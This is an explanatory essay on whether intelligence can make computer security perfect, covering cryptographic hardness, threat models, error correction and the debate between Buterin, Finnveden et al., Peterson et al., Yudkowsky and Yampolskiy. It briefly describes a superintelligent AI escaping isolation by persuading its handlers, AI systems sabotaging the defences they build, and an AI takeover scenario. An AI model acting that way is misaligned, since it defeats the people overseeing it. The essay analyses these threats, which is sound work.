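# Can intelligence make security perfect? Computational hardness and physical impossibility

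## What it means to call a system secure

Computer security is the study of how to make a computer system behave as its owner intends while somebody tries to make it do something else. Much of it depends on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and detecting changes to them. Armies and intelligence services were once the main users of cryptography. Now everyone who visits a secured website relies on it, often unknowingly, as Katz and Lindell point out in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023).

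Over the millennia people have devised many ciphers that looked unbreakable until somebody broke them. Whether this had to happen is an open question. A far more intelligent designer might be able to make a system that no attacker would ever breach, or the flaws might come from the task itself, in which case no degree of intelligence would be enough. Answering the question requires being clear about what "secure" means, since the word covers several different claims, and about what kind of obstacle the attacker faces.

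### Assets, attackers and threat models

An asset is whatever the defender wants to protect. ASPR, a US health-preparedness agency, uses the standards institute NIST's definition, "anything that has value to an organization", which includes people and computing devices. The attacker, or adversary, is any person, group or government that intends to do harm. In technical work, the attacker may also be a machine.

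A breach is an event in which the attacker brings about what the defender meant to prevent. Saltzer and Schroeder set out many of the field's design principles in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They divided breaches into the unauthorized release of information, its unauthorized modification, and the denial of its use to people entitled to it. Firing a bullet into a computer counts as denial of use. They added that the intruder may well be a legitimate user of the system who oversteps what the owner allows, so keeping outsiders out is not enough.

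A defender cannot prepare for an attacker without assuming something about them. The threat model is the defender's set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can do. *What is Security?* (2023), a set of MIT course notes, gives the example of a cash machine. The attacker in this model can insert a malformed card and type any PIN, but cannot take a jackhammer to the casing. A security goal goes with the model, for instance that an attacker has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing for a given customer, which is the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN in one try.

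The model and the goal together define what "secure" means for this machine. A definition can fail to fit the world, even though it can't be wrong the way software can. One airline let business-class passengers change their flight at any time without a fee. A customer noticed that he could board, fly, and then change the ticket, so he could take any number of flights for the price of one. The system did what its designers had specified, but they had forgotten to require that the airline get paid for each flight. Threat models have similar gaps. Many services send login codes by text message, assuming that only the customer receives texts sent to the customer's number. Attackers have got round this by persuading a phone shop clerk to issue them a new SIM card for that number.

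Nearly every threat model follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the complete design of the system and lacks only the key, a piece of secret data that the owner can change. This assumption is practical because attackers tend to learn how a system works sooner or later, and replacing a leaked key is much easier than redesigning the system.

### A claim about every attack

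Calling a system secure means claiming that every attack the threat model permits will fail. This sets security apart from ordinary reliability. If a car maker switches a stereo on 10,000 times and it plays each time, the maker has good evidence that it works. But the test gives almost no evidence that the stereo can withstand an attacker who plugs in a USB device and takes control of the car by sending one carefully built sequence of data. Random testing will almost never find that sequence.

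Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement", and thought it hard to prove that a system meets it, because that means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made a logical argument from this. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security concerns everything that might still happen. From outside, a system with no flaws looks the same as one whose flaws nobody has found yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not prove that the password is safe, or refute the prediction that a thief will eventually guess it.

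*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophy of science to describe how claims of security improve through counterexamples. Karl Popper held that scientific theories advance when somebody finds an observation that contradicts them, and Imre Lakatos gave a similar account of mathematical theorems. Deduction can also support a universal claim. Nobody has checked every even number, but anyone can prove that the square of an even number is even. A designer can likewise try to deduce that all permitted attacks fail. The deduction has to start from assumptions about the attacker, and as Herley notes, a single successful attack can refute an assumption about what the attacker cannot do.

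### Three meanings of "perfect"

People who call a system perfectly secure may mean that no attack can exist. In this strict sense, no attacker allowed by the threat model can succeed at all, or can do better than a blind guess. The definition has to allow for guessing because nothing can stop a thief from guessing a four-digit PIN by luck.

They may also mean that no attack is feasible. An attack exists, often a well-known one such as trying every key until one works, but it would take more time or equipment than any attacker has. Such a system can offer near-perfect security, meaning that the chance of a breach over the whole period of interest is above zero but negligible.

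People who call a system secure may mean only that nobody has found an attack. How strong that evidence is depends on who looked for one and for how long.

The history of DES, a former US encryption standard, shows how easily different claims about security can be confused. DES had 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, so from the day it was published an attacker could in principle break it by trying them all. US standards agencies asserted that the cipher was safe even against powerful attackers, which was a claim about feasibility. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman disputed that claim in 1977, arguing that the keys were too short. Today, according to MIT, trying every key costs only a modest sum. MIT had to replace DES in its own login system.

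A more intelligent attacker may find an attack that everyone else has missed, or a shortcut that makes a hopelessly slow attack practical, but cannot break a system for which no attack exists.

### What stops the courier

Suppose a merchant sends a sealed package containing a message to her partner in another city, and the courier is the attacker. He has the package for a week. He can open it, copy the contents and reseal it, using any tools he likes, but he cannot enter the merchant's house or her partner's. The merchant wants to keep him from learning what the message says. Several kinds of barrier might stop him, and for each we can ask which assumptions would have to be false for him to read the message.

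The courier may lack the information he needs to read the message. In a method called the one-time pad, the merchant enciphers the text with a random key that is as long as the text, known only to her and her partner, and used only once. Every possible text of that length then fits what the courier holds equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not help him. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. The courier could read the message only if he knew something about the key, perhaps because the merchant chose it in a predictable way or used it twice.

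A law of physics may make the theft impossible. Suppose the message is a price that is worth stealing only during the first hundredth of a second after the merchant writes it down, and the courier's accomplice is more than 3,000 kilometres away. Light needs a hundredth of a second to cover that distance and no signal travels faster, so the accomplice cannot get the price in time. He could do so only if the physics were wrong or he were nearer than the merchant believes. A steel strongbox does not give this kind of security, because someone with the right torch can cut it open.

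Most modern cryptography relies on computational hardness, meaning that a problem takes too many steps to solve in practice. Suppose the merchant encrypts a long letter with a short key, say 128 random bits. The courier now has enough information to find the key, since in practice only one key will turn the letter into sensible text. He can recognize that key when he tries it, but trying every key would take too long. The merchant still has a weaker guarantee than with the one-time pad, because nobody has proved that there is no quick method of finding the key. Such ciphers are built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and nobody has proved that any exist. The computer scientist Yuval Ishai said in Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* that most cryptographers believe at least some secure cryptography exists, and do not expect a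 proof soon.

The last barrier is correct construction, since even a secure design can be built wrongly. The merchant may have chosen an excellent cipher but pressed so hard with her pen that the plain text shows on the sheet underneath, which she used for the envelope. The courier could then read the message because what the merchant made does not match what she designed. In *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, maraoz similarly defines a software vulnerability as a mismatch between what the programmer intended and what the program does. His examples include The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, which lost about $50 million in 2016. Its developers meant to let investors withdraw their own money, but they had not considered that a single transaction could trigger the withdrawal many times. The attacker took far more than his share without breaking any cipher.

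Real systems depend on several of these barriers together. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that attention to mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" may produce false confidence in the whole system, and the merchant's envelope is an example.

### Growth, bits and keys

Computational hardness depends on how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3. In exponential time, each added bit multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, which is 2 for 2^n. The last column below assumes a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

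| n | n^3 | 2^n | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, a task that takes n^3 steps and one that takes 2^n steps require almost the same amount of work. At n = 100, the machine finishes the n^3 task in a thousandth of a second, while the 2^n task takes vastly longer. Faster hardware does little to close this gap. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle an n ten times as large when the work is n^3, but only about ten more bits when it is 2^n. This favours the defender, because each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work but adds little to the defender's. The advantage holds only if the attacker's best method really is exponential and the key is long enough, and DES failed because its key was too short.

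Cryptographers measure the work needed to break a system in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps in the best known attack. A cipher with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 steps to break, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about eleven trillion years. The number drops when somebody finds a better attack through cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on the mathematics of a scheme. It can also be lower than the length of the key. Triple DES applies DES with three keys, 168 bits in all, but *Recommendation for Key Management*, a NIST draft (Barker and Barker, 2025), rates it at only 112 bits of security.

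The security that a given number of bits provides depends on the threat model. Six random lower-case letters allow about 309 million passwords, or 28 bits. An attacker would need about 3,500 years to try them all on a website that permits ten guesses an hour, but only a third of a second if he has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords and can test a billion a second on his own machine.

In symmetric cryptography the sender and the receiver hold the same secret key, as if the merchant and her partner each had a copy of the key to one box. They must share it beforehand without the courier getting it. Public-key cryptography avoids the need to share a secret by using a pair of related keys. The partner publishes one and keeps the other private, as if she handed out open padlocks that anyone could close but only she could unlock. The merchant must still check that the padlock is her partner's,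 since a courier who substitutes his own can open the box. Key pairs are also used for digital signatures. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

The security of public-key encryption can't come from missing information, because the published key contains enough information to work out a matching private key. Barker and Barker write that nobody can use the public key to determine the private one, which has to mean that doing so would take too long. These keys also have to be longer because there are known shortcuts for breaking them. For 128 bits of security, the draft lists a 128-bit key for AES, the symmetric cipher that succeeded DES, and a 3,072-bit key for RSA, a public-key scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. For 256 bits of security, RSA needs a 15,360-bit key.

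Those figures assume an attacker with ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with far less effort than it would need to search for a 128-bit AES key. Barker and Barker acknowledge that this possibility, along with advances in ordinary cryptanalysis, has put the use of a single number in doubt. For post-quantum cryptography, schemes that run on ordinary computers but should resist attackers who have quantum ones, the draft uses five categories instead. Each category sets the minimum effort an attack must take by comparing it with a familiar task, such as a search for an AES key of a given length.

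## The argument that enough intelligence makes security nearly perfect

Several writers believe that a sufficiently intelligent defender could make a system nearly perfectly secure, so that the chance of a breach stays negligible for as long as anyone needs it to. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every breach exploits a flaw in the system.
2. Whoever understands the system best can find its flaws before an attacker does.
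3. The defender chooses the design, and can rebuild the system after an attack.
4. Copies and error correction keep a sound system from decaying.
5. A defender with enough intelligence can therefore push the chance of a breach as low as they want.

A lucky guess exploits no flaw, but it falls within the small risk that the conclusion allows.

### Who makes the argument

The most ambitious version of this argument is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines whether an institution could pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The institution's founders could then store a detailed account of their values without loss, and have AI systems that share those values do all the essential work. With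 uncontested military and economic power, those systems could also stop anyone from overthrowing the institution. A breach here is anything that ends the institution or changes its values against the founders' wishes.

The three authors claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilization. Holden Karnofsky had called his own case for such lasting societies "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on Cold Takes, and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it.

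Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this argument to computer systems. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in the worse of two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. Many security professionals think that true cybersecurity is a lost cause and that defenders can only patch bugs quickly as they turn up. Buterin thinks the "endgame" strongly favours defence, and acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view.

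*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, discusses the worry that a few people in a small laboratory might use advanced nanotechnology, the precise control of the structure of matter, to build weapons without any satellite detecting them. The paper proposes a decentralized network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to humans unless they detected activity that met criteria agreed in advance. Governments could rely on this network only if its software were secure, since whoever took control of it could spy on everybody or hide a weapons programme.

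### Finding the flaws first

The claim that every breach exploits a flaw is true only if "flaw" covers more than mistakes in code. A thief who talks a phone shop clerk into issuing a new SIM card exploits no programming error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent AI on secure, isolated hardware might escape by persuading its handlers to release it, even if it could only send them text. Peterson and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they find that degree of gullibility implausible and suggest experiments to measure it. They take hidden trapdoors in computer chips more seriously, because a proof about software gives no protection if the factory has secretly altered the chip that runs the software.

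One can reply that clerks, handlers and chip factories are also parts of the system. This makes the premise true almost by definition, but the defender then has to understand far more than a program.

Buterin thinks developers will have an advantage over attackers in securing the program itself because they see the code first. Programmers commonly run automatic checks whenever they change software. If those checks included a highly intelligent bug finder, developers could fix everything it found before release, and an attacker who later ran an equally good one would find nothing.

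The developer has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the developer has a 99% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the program will probably be released with at least one flaw. More intelligence helps, because raising the chance of finding each flaw to 99.99% raises the chance of finding them all to about 99%. An attacker using the same tool as the developer will tend to miss the same flaws, so a missed flaw is dangerous mainly when the attacker has a better or different tool.

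Buterin accepts that, in the short term, an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find lots of bugs. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* raises the possibility that attackers will use AI to search for vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months beforehand. It leaves open how much AI will help defenders. Peterson and colleagues had also expected attack software that finds new flaws while in contact with its target. They thought it would probably arrive before AGI and that the computer systems now in use would not survive it.

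Buterin supports his optimism with a falling number of bugs per thousand lines of code in software written with the best security techniques. This evidence is weak because the figures come from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and because a lower rate per line does not mean fewer bugs if programs grow longer. He expects programs to grow, since developers of software that is not critical for security will probably use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He also expects flaws to persist where people's intentions are too complicated to state accurately.

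In his view, neither exception covers a question such as whether an attacker can take full control of a machine that keeps people alive. The DAO fits this reasoning fairly well, because its developers' intention takes one sentence to state: no investor should withdraw more than their share. Peterson and colleagues think the program should have gone through more code review or, preferably, a formal proof of correctness. But the DAO also shows that people release software with money at stake before doing the work that would make it safe.

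### Choosing the ground and rebuilding

Unlike an army, which has to defend the terrain it finds, the designer of a computer system decides what an attacker will face. Peterson and colleagues think that most of the techniques needed for largely secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Their main example is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or a device only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. A calculator program that never receives the token for the owner's letters can't read them, even if an attacker has taken it over. They believe these techniques would be adequate if society could rebuild all of computing on them from scratch.

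Society is unlikely to replace the existing foundations of computing, because a software economy worth trillions of dollars depends on them. Peterson and colleagues report that a security mechanism which costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative has little chance of wide adoption. Their remedy for chip trapdoors is to run an openly published processor design on reprogrammable chips, with a different random layout on each one, so that any alteration that corrupted most of them would be visible under an electron microscope. They estimate that this would cut performance by at least a factor of ten, and call it unadoptable. They think that even after a major breach, organizations would put more effort into familiar techniques that do not work, because those count as best practice.

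They hope a secure system will grow up alongside the old one and gradually replace it, as personal computers displaced mainframes. Some building codes take a similarly gradual approach, requiring owners to reinforce a house against earthquakes only when they next renovate. The secure system might start with cryptocurrencies, since thieves attack them constantly and the weak ones fail early.

The designers already know what to build, but nobody wants to pay for it. More intelligence could help by making rebuilding much cheaper. Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, as the scenario assumes, the second strongest should be able to install physical defences such as sensors and air filters in buildings by then. The same reasoning would apply to replacing old software.

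Designing the defence in advance can be dangerous. Peterson and colleagues point out that engineers will be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it, which gives defenders time to prepare. This lead time also gives each government a reason to fear that a rival will build it first and attack, and so a reason to strike first. They see no simple answer to this.

More basically, rebuilding after a breach cannot make a stolen secret private again. After the theft from The DAO, the Ethereum community changed its software to create a version of the ledger in which the thief had never received the money. Peterson and colleagues regard this as a terrible precedent, because users had understood that nobody could overrule the code, but the change did undo the loss. Nothing similar is possible once an attacker has read a private letter. Rebuilding therefore supports the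 argument for near-perfect security better for institutions and ledgers than for secrets, which the defender has to protect without a single failure.

### Copies, votes and shared flaws

Even a sound system can decay, as disks fail and stray particles flip bits in memory. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose countering this with digital error correction. In the simplest version, the defender keeps several copies of the data and uses the version that most of them agree on. The same method works for computation if several machines perform each part of a calculation and pass on the most common answer.

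Suppose that each of three copies fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two copies fail or when all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The system fails about 0.03% of the time, which makes it more than thirty times as reliable as a single copy. With five copies, it fails about 0.001% of the time. The hardware needed for each step of a calculation grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs roughly twice as many copies at each step as one of a million steps for the same overall reliability.

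This depends on the failures being independent. Finnveden and his co-authors think that is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but a bad one for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys a computer and every copy inside it. They suggest keeping copies in many places around the world and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

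A deliberate attacker can make the failures coincide. If all three copies run the same software, a message that breaks one will break the others, and an attacker who can send that message at will can defeat the vote every time. Even a small overlap in failures makes the system much less reliable. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared flaw that brings down every copy at once. The system then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would if the failures were independent, and adding more copies can't get that below 0.1%.

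The defender can have separate teams build the copies with different programs and chips, so that the attacker has to find several flaws instead of one. Buterin describes the same idea in a passage he labels science fiction, where a person whose mind runs in a robot keeps a backup on Mars in a robot of another brand. Diversity reduces the overlap in flaws but may not remove it, because teams that work from the same faulty specification will all build in the same fault. Finnveden et al. name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack might cause worldwide trouble in a centralized world that it could not cause in a more divided one.

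The three authors describe another gap in error correction when they discuss whether AI systems might gradually change their goals. Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't protect against harmful changes that come from running those programs correctly on new information. Many attacks on software work this way. The machine does exactly what a flawed program tells it to do with the attacker's input, and error correction preserves the flaw along with the rest of the program.

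Finnveden and his co-authors propose that their institution return its AI systems to a tested state at frequent intervals and have less exposed copies supervise the ones that learn new things. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from troublesome information altogether, and in the extreme case halt technological and philosophical progress. Ordinary defenders accept the same tradeoff when they make a computer safer by disconnecting it from the internet, which limits what it can do.

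### How small the yearly risk has to be

If a system has the same chance p of a breach every year, and the years are independent, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^T. To have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, it needs

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.000105

To have a 90% chance of going a thousand years without a breach, a system needs a yearly risk of about 0.0105%, or one breach in 9,500 years on average. For the same chance over a million years, the yearly risk has to be a thousand times smaller, about one in 9.5 million. A risk of 1% a year might seem tolerable to a business, but it gives the system only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

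Natural hazards alone could use up this allowance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A civilization that faced this risk for a million years would have only a 37% chance of avoiding both. They argue that a civilization run by AI would be much hardier, since it could survive years of darkened skies on nuclear power or stored energy.

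A constant risk of a breach, however small, makes one nearly certain eventually, so a defender who wants permanent security has to keep reducing the risk. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to secure the next few centuries. If the risk is 1% in the first year and falls by a tenth every year after that, the chance that no breach ever happens is about 90%. But a shared flaw that nobody can remove would stop the risk from falling below a certain level.

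Confirming that the risk is so low is also hard. To establish with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly risk is below 0.0105%, a defender would need about 28,000 years without a breach, against attackers who never improved. Watching 28,000 identical systems for one year would be a poor substitute, since a single undiscovered flaw might compromise them all the year after. The defender can instead calculate the risk from the reliability of the parts, as in the example of the three copies, but the result depends on the assumption that the parts fail independently, which is the weakest point in the argument. Intelligence may well make the risk very small and still leave no way to confirm that it is small enough.

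### A smarter defender, or smarter everyone

Whether more intelligence favours the defender depends on who gets it. A defender who becomes more intelligent while the attacker stays the same can check more code, foresee more tricks and respond faster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have this situation in mind. The institution they describe does not need superhuman AI, because its loyal AI systems far outnumber people and rival AI systems and can watch all potential attackers closely. They acknowledge that these systems might be unable to follow what a more capable rival was doing, so the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, perhaps by banning anything better than its own. Their main exception is an alien civilization, which might be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first met. Their argument applies to a defender with a permanent lead, so it does not show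 much about a contest between equals.

Buterin's claim is about both sides growing more intelligent together. He thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants AI capabilities spread widely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained how the pattern of growth affects a lead. If both sides' abilities double every year, a side that is six months ahead stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio widens. Suppose each side's ability is proportional to one divided by the time left until some date of explosive growth, and the leader's date comes six months sooner. The leader is 1.1 times as capable five years before its date, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before.

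Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks that a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome, and that AI generally favours offence over defence. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems tolerable, since an AI would need several years to roll out the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people build defences in time, and asked why nobody had already made an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. Abram Demski objected that in the scenario the defensive technology would come from the same AI systems that were planning the attack, and they could make it badly.

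These objections are mostly about whether defenders will have good tools in time, and they do little to challenge Buterin's view of the long run. In a September 2026 post reported by Crowdfund Insider (2026), he was still optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term but saw the transition as the main problem. He was disputing a prediction that AI would undermine confidence in Bitcoin's security and halve its price, and he called the chance of a real break in Bitcoin's underlying cryptography "tiny".

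Cryptography gives some support to the idea that equal growth in attackers' and defenders' capabilities favours defence, since a slightly longer key makes up for faster computers on both sides. But greater intelligence may also give the attacker a better method than trying every key.

Peterson and colleagues argue that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, its security "is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". Defenders would only have to become clever enough to build such a system once, rather than keep up with attackers, and they think people could do this well before anyone builds AGI. Their best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has a machine-checked proof of security and withstood a simulated attack by a professional team. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its mathematical model describes. Greater intelligence doesn't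 help an attacker against the part that the proof covers, but it may help them find a false assumption about the chip or persuade the person who runs the machine. Peterson and colleagues therefore combine formal methods with other safeguards, such as incentives and monitoring, and claim only that the result could be adequately secure, since perfect security "might ultimately be unattainable".

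## The argument that no design is perfect

Many people in the field go further than Peterson and colleagues and say that perfect security does not exist. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a page from a university course, has students start from that premise and treat security as a matter of weighing risks. People who defend the premise tend to conflate several arguments, any one of which could be right while the rest are wrong. Some defenders point out that designers have blind spots, or that a design addresses only the threats its designers thought of. Others claim that complete safety is impossible in principle, or that computer scientists have proved that no program can reliably check other programs.

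### Blind spots

In a memo to amateur cipher designers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone, including the best cryptographers, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The hard part, he said, is creating one that nobody else can break after years of trying. Schneier notes in *Schneier's Law* that the idea is older. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, remarked in 1864 that everybody with a little knowledge of codebreaking felt sure he could make a cipher that nobody else could read. Schneier's own point is that people invent a cipher, fail to break it, and take their failure as evidence that it is unbreakable.

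A reader's comment under that post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a cipher he thought would defeat the best-equipped intelligence agencies. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in simple codebreaking. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the new version in two days.

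A designer's failure to break their own cipher is weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 amateur ciphers are sound, and that an amateur has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a bad one. The amateurs will catch 99 of the 990 bad ciphers, leaving 891 bad ones and 10 sound ones. A cipher that its designer could not break then has a 1.1% chance of being sound, barely higher than the initial 1%. If experts who would find 99.9% of the flaws examine the ciphers instead, only about one bad cipher remains, and a cipher they could not break has a 91% chance of being sound.

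Schneier's team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, its own candidate to succeed DES, along with simplified versions of it. Schneier thought the cipher's strength lay in this analysis, since anyone could have designed something similar.

Greater intelligence helps, because a more capable analyst's failure to find an attack is better evidence that none exists. But the 91% depends on knowing how many flaws the experts would miss. The most capable analyst in the world can't know how many they miss, because nobody else can catch those flaws until an attacker does. This limits what designers can know about their systems, but it does not show that every system has a flaw. Schneier accepts that even amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers.

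### The security mindset

Security professionals try to overcome blind spots by practising thinking about how to make things fail, whereas engineers, according to Schneier (2008) in *The Security Mindset*, think about how to make them work. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address. His friend was surprised that a company would post ants to people, but Schneier was more interested that it would post live ants to anyone the buyer named. He also describes SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

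Several readers objected that good engineers study failure too. One replied that engineers mostly study failures with unintelligent causes, such as floods and lightning strikes, whereas security professionals study failures that someone causes deliberately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that imagining attacks, which he calls "ordinary paranoia," is the easier half of the skill, and that the harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. He argues this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group.

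His main example is a computer that keeps a file of its users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. He might go on to hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly will probably get the seventh key as easily as the first. A better design stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way function. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so an attacker who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type in.

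This design relies on fewer assumptions, but still on some. The hash function may have a hidden weakness, a user may choose "password" as a password, or an attacker may read the password from the computer's memory just after the user enters it. The security expert in the dialogue would therefore protect the file as well. She admits that people with the security mindset sometimes build systems that fail.

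She does not conclude that flaws are inevitable. She says that if a system has no way of misbehaving, a designer with an IQ of 140 has nothing to fear from an attacker with an IQ of 160, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". But such a system is very hard to build, because a program, like the car stereo, can have flaws that only a deliberate attacker will find. A kilobyte of input allows about 10^2,400 possibilities, and even if 10^100 of them cause misbehaviour, random testing will not find one before the end of the universe.

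### An attack from outside the model

A blind spot does the most damage in the threat model, because careful work within the model can't make up for it. During the Second World War, the US military enciphered teleprinter messages with one-time tapes, a mechanical form of the one-time pad. A teleprinter represents each letter as five on-or-off signals. Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer combined these with random signals from the tape.

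In 1943, Bell engineers noticed small spikes on an oscilloscope while one of these mixers was running, and found that they could read the original message from the spikes, according to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology. Citing a report that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2008, the trade publication Interference Technology adds that the oscilloscope was in a distant part of the laboratory, and that the military doubted the danger and challenged Bell to prove it. The engineers did so from across the street from an Army cryptography centre in New York.

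Nobody had broken the cipher. Its guarantee covers an attacker who sees only the enciphered message, but the mixer was also giving off the plain one, much as the merchant's pen left its mark on the envelope. Such gaps persisted long after the war. The 1998 issue of Crypto-Gram that contained Schneier's memo also announced a paper demonstrating side-channel attacks on three ciphers, including DES. These attacks exploit measurements of a device, such as its running time or power use.

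Physicists in 1943 knew that changing electric currents give off radiation, so a more thoughtful designer could have foreseen the leak. Other gaps may depend on physics that nobody has discovered yet. Intelligence can reduce omissions in a threat model, and so can relying on fewer assumptions. A model may even be complete, but its designer can't confirm this because nobody has a full list of possible attacks to check it against.

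### The claim that complete safety is impossible

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no safe design for superintelligent AI exists. In his view, making AI safe would require perfect security for every computer system, and "perfect security is impossible and even good security is rare". He also repeats what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, that every security system eventually fails.

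No observation could refute that thesis, for the same reason that Herley's fifteen years with a weak password do not refute the prediction that a thief will guess it. The thesis also does not follow from the fact that some risk always remains. As the previous section showed, a system whose yearly risk of failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year has about a 90% chance of never failing.

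Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can fully control an AI starts from a paradox. Suppose an AI has to follow every order literally, and someone orders it to disobey. Whatever it does, he argues, it violates the order, so it is not under full control. At the other extreme, people could let the AI decide what is best for them, but then they would not be in control at all. In between, an AI might interpret orders sensibly or try to work out what the person really wants. He thinks these intermediate arrangements trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither.

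The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. This is true even of very simple machines, but a cash machine that rejects contradictory commands is no easier to rob. A security goal specifies what must never happen, and a designer can leave impossible demands out of it.

He also argues that because a general intelligence can make infinitely many decisions, its defenders have to secure an infinite space, while an attacker needs only one way in. He concedes that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable and safe, and thinks this is possible for narrow systems because their choices are finite. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof about the squares of even numbers does. A complicated system may be hard to verify because it is not regular enough for any manageable proof to cover all its cases.

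Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to people who called safe AI impossible. Yudkowsky argued that their claim covers every approach anyone has thought of or ever will, so a single counterexample would refute it. He compared it to the claim that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine. He also said that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out or that a person sees no way to do it. Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense.

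Yudkowsky is right about the logic, but in security a counterexample is hard to recognize. Someone who believes that perfect security is possible is claiming:

*There is a design such that every permitted attack on it fails.*

Someone who denies it is claiming:

*For every design, there is a permitted attack that succeeds.*

A single unbreakable design would refute the claim that no design is perfect. One flight was enough to prove that aeroplanes could fly, but no number of failed attacks can prove that a design is unbreakable. That requires a deductive proof, which exists for some threat models. The one-time pad, for example, is perfectly secure within its own model, so the claim that no design is perfect is false unless it is about the world outside the model.

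Yampolskiy himself quotes the computer scientist Lipton, who warns that people are often careless about which methods an impossibility proof covers. A proof that one kind of method cannot solve a problem is a reason to look at other kinds.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, an impossibility result in computer science, covers properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it produces for which inputs, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has the property. "Never prints the owner's password, whatever the input" is such a property, so no leak detector can be right about every program.

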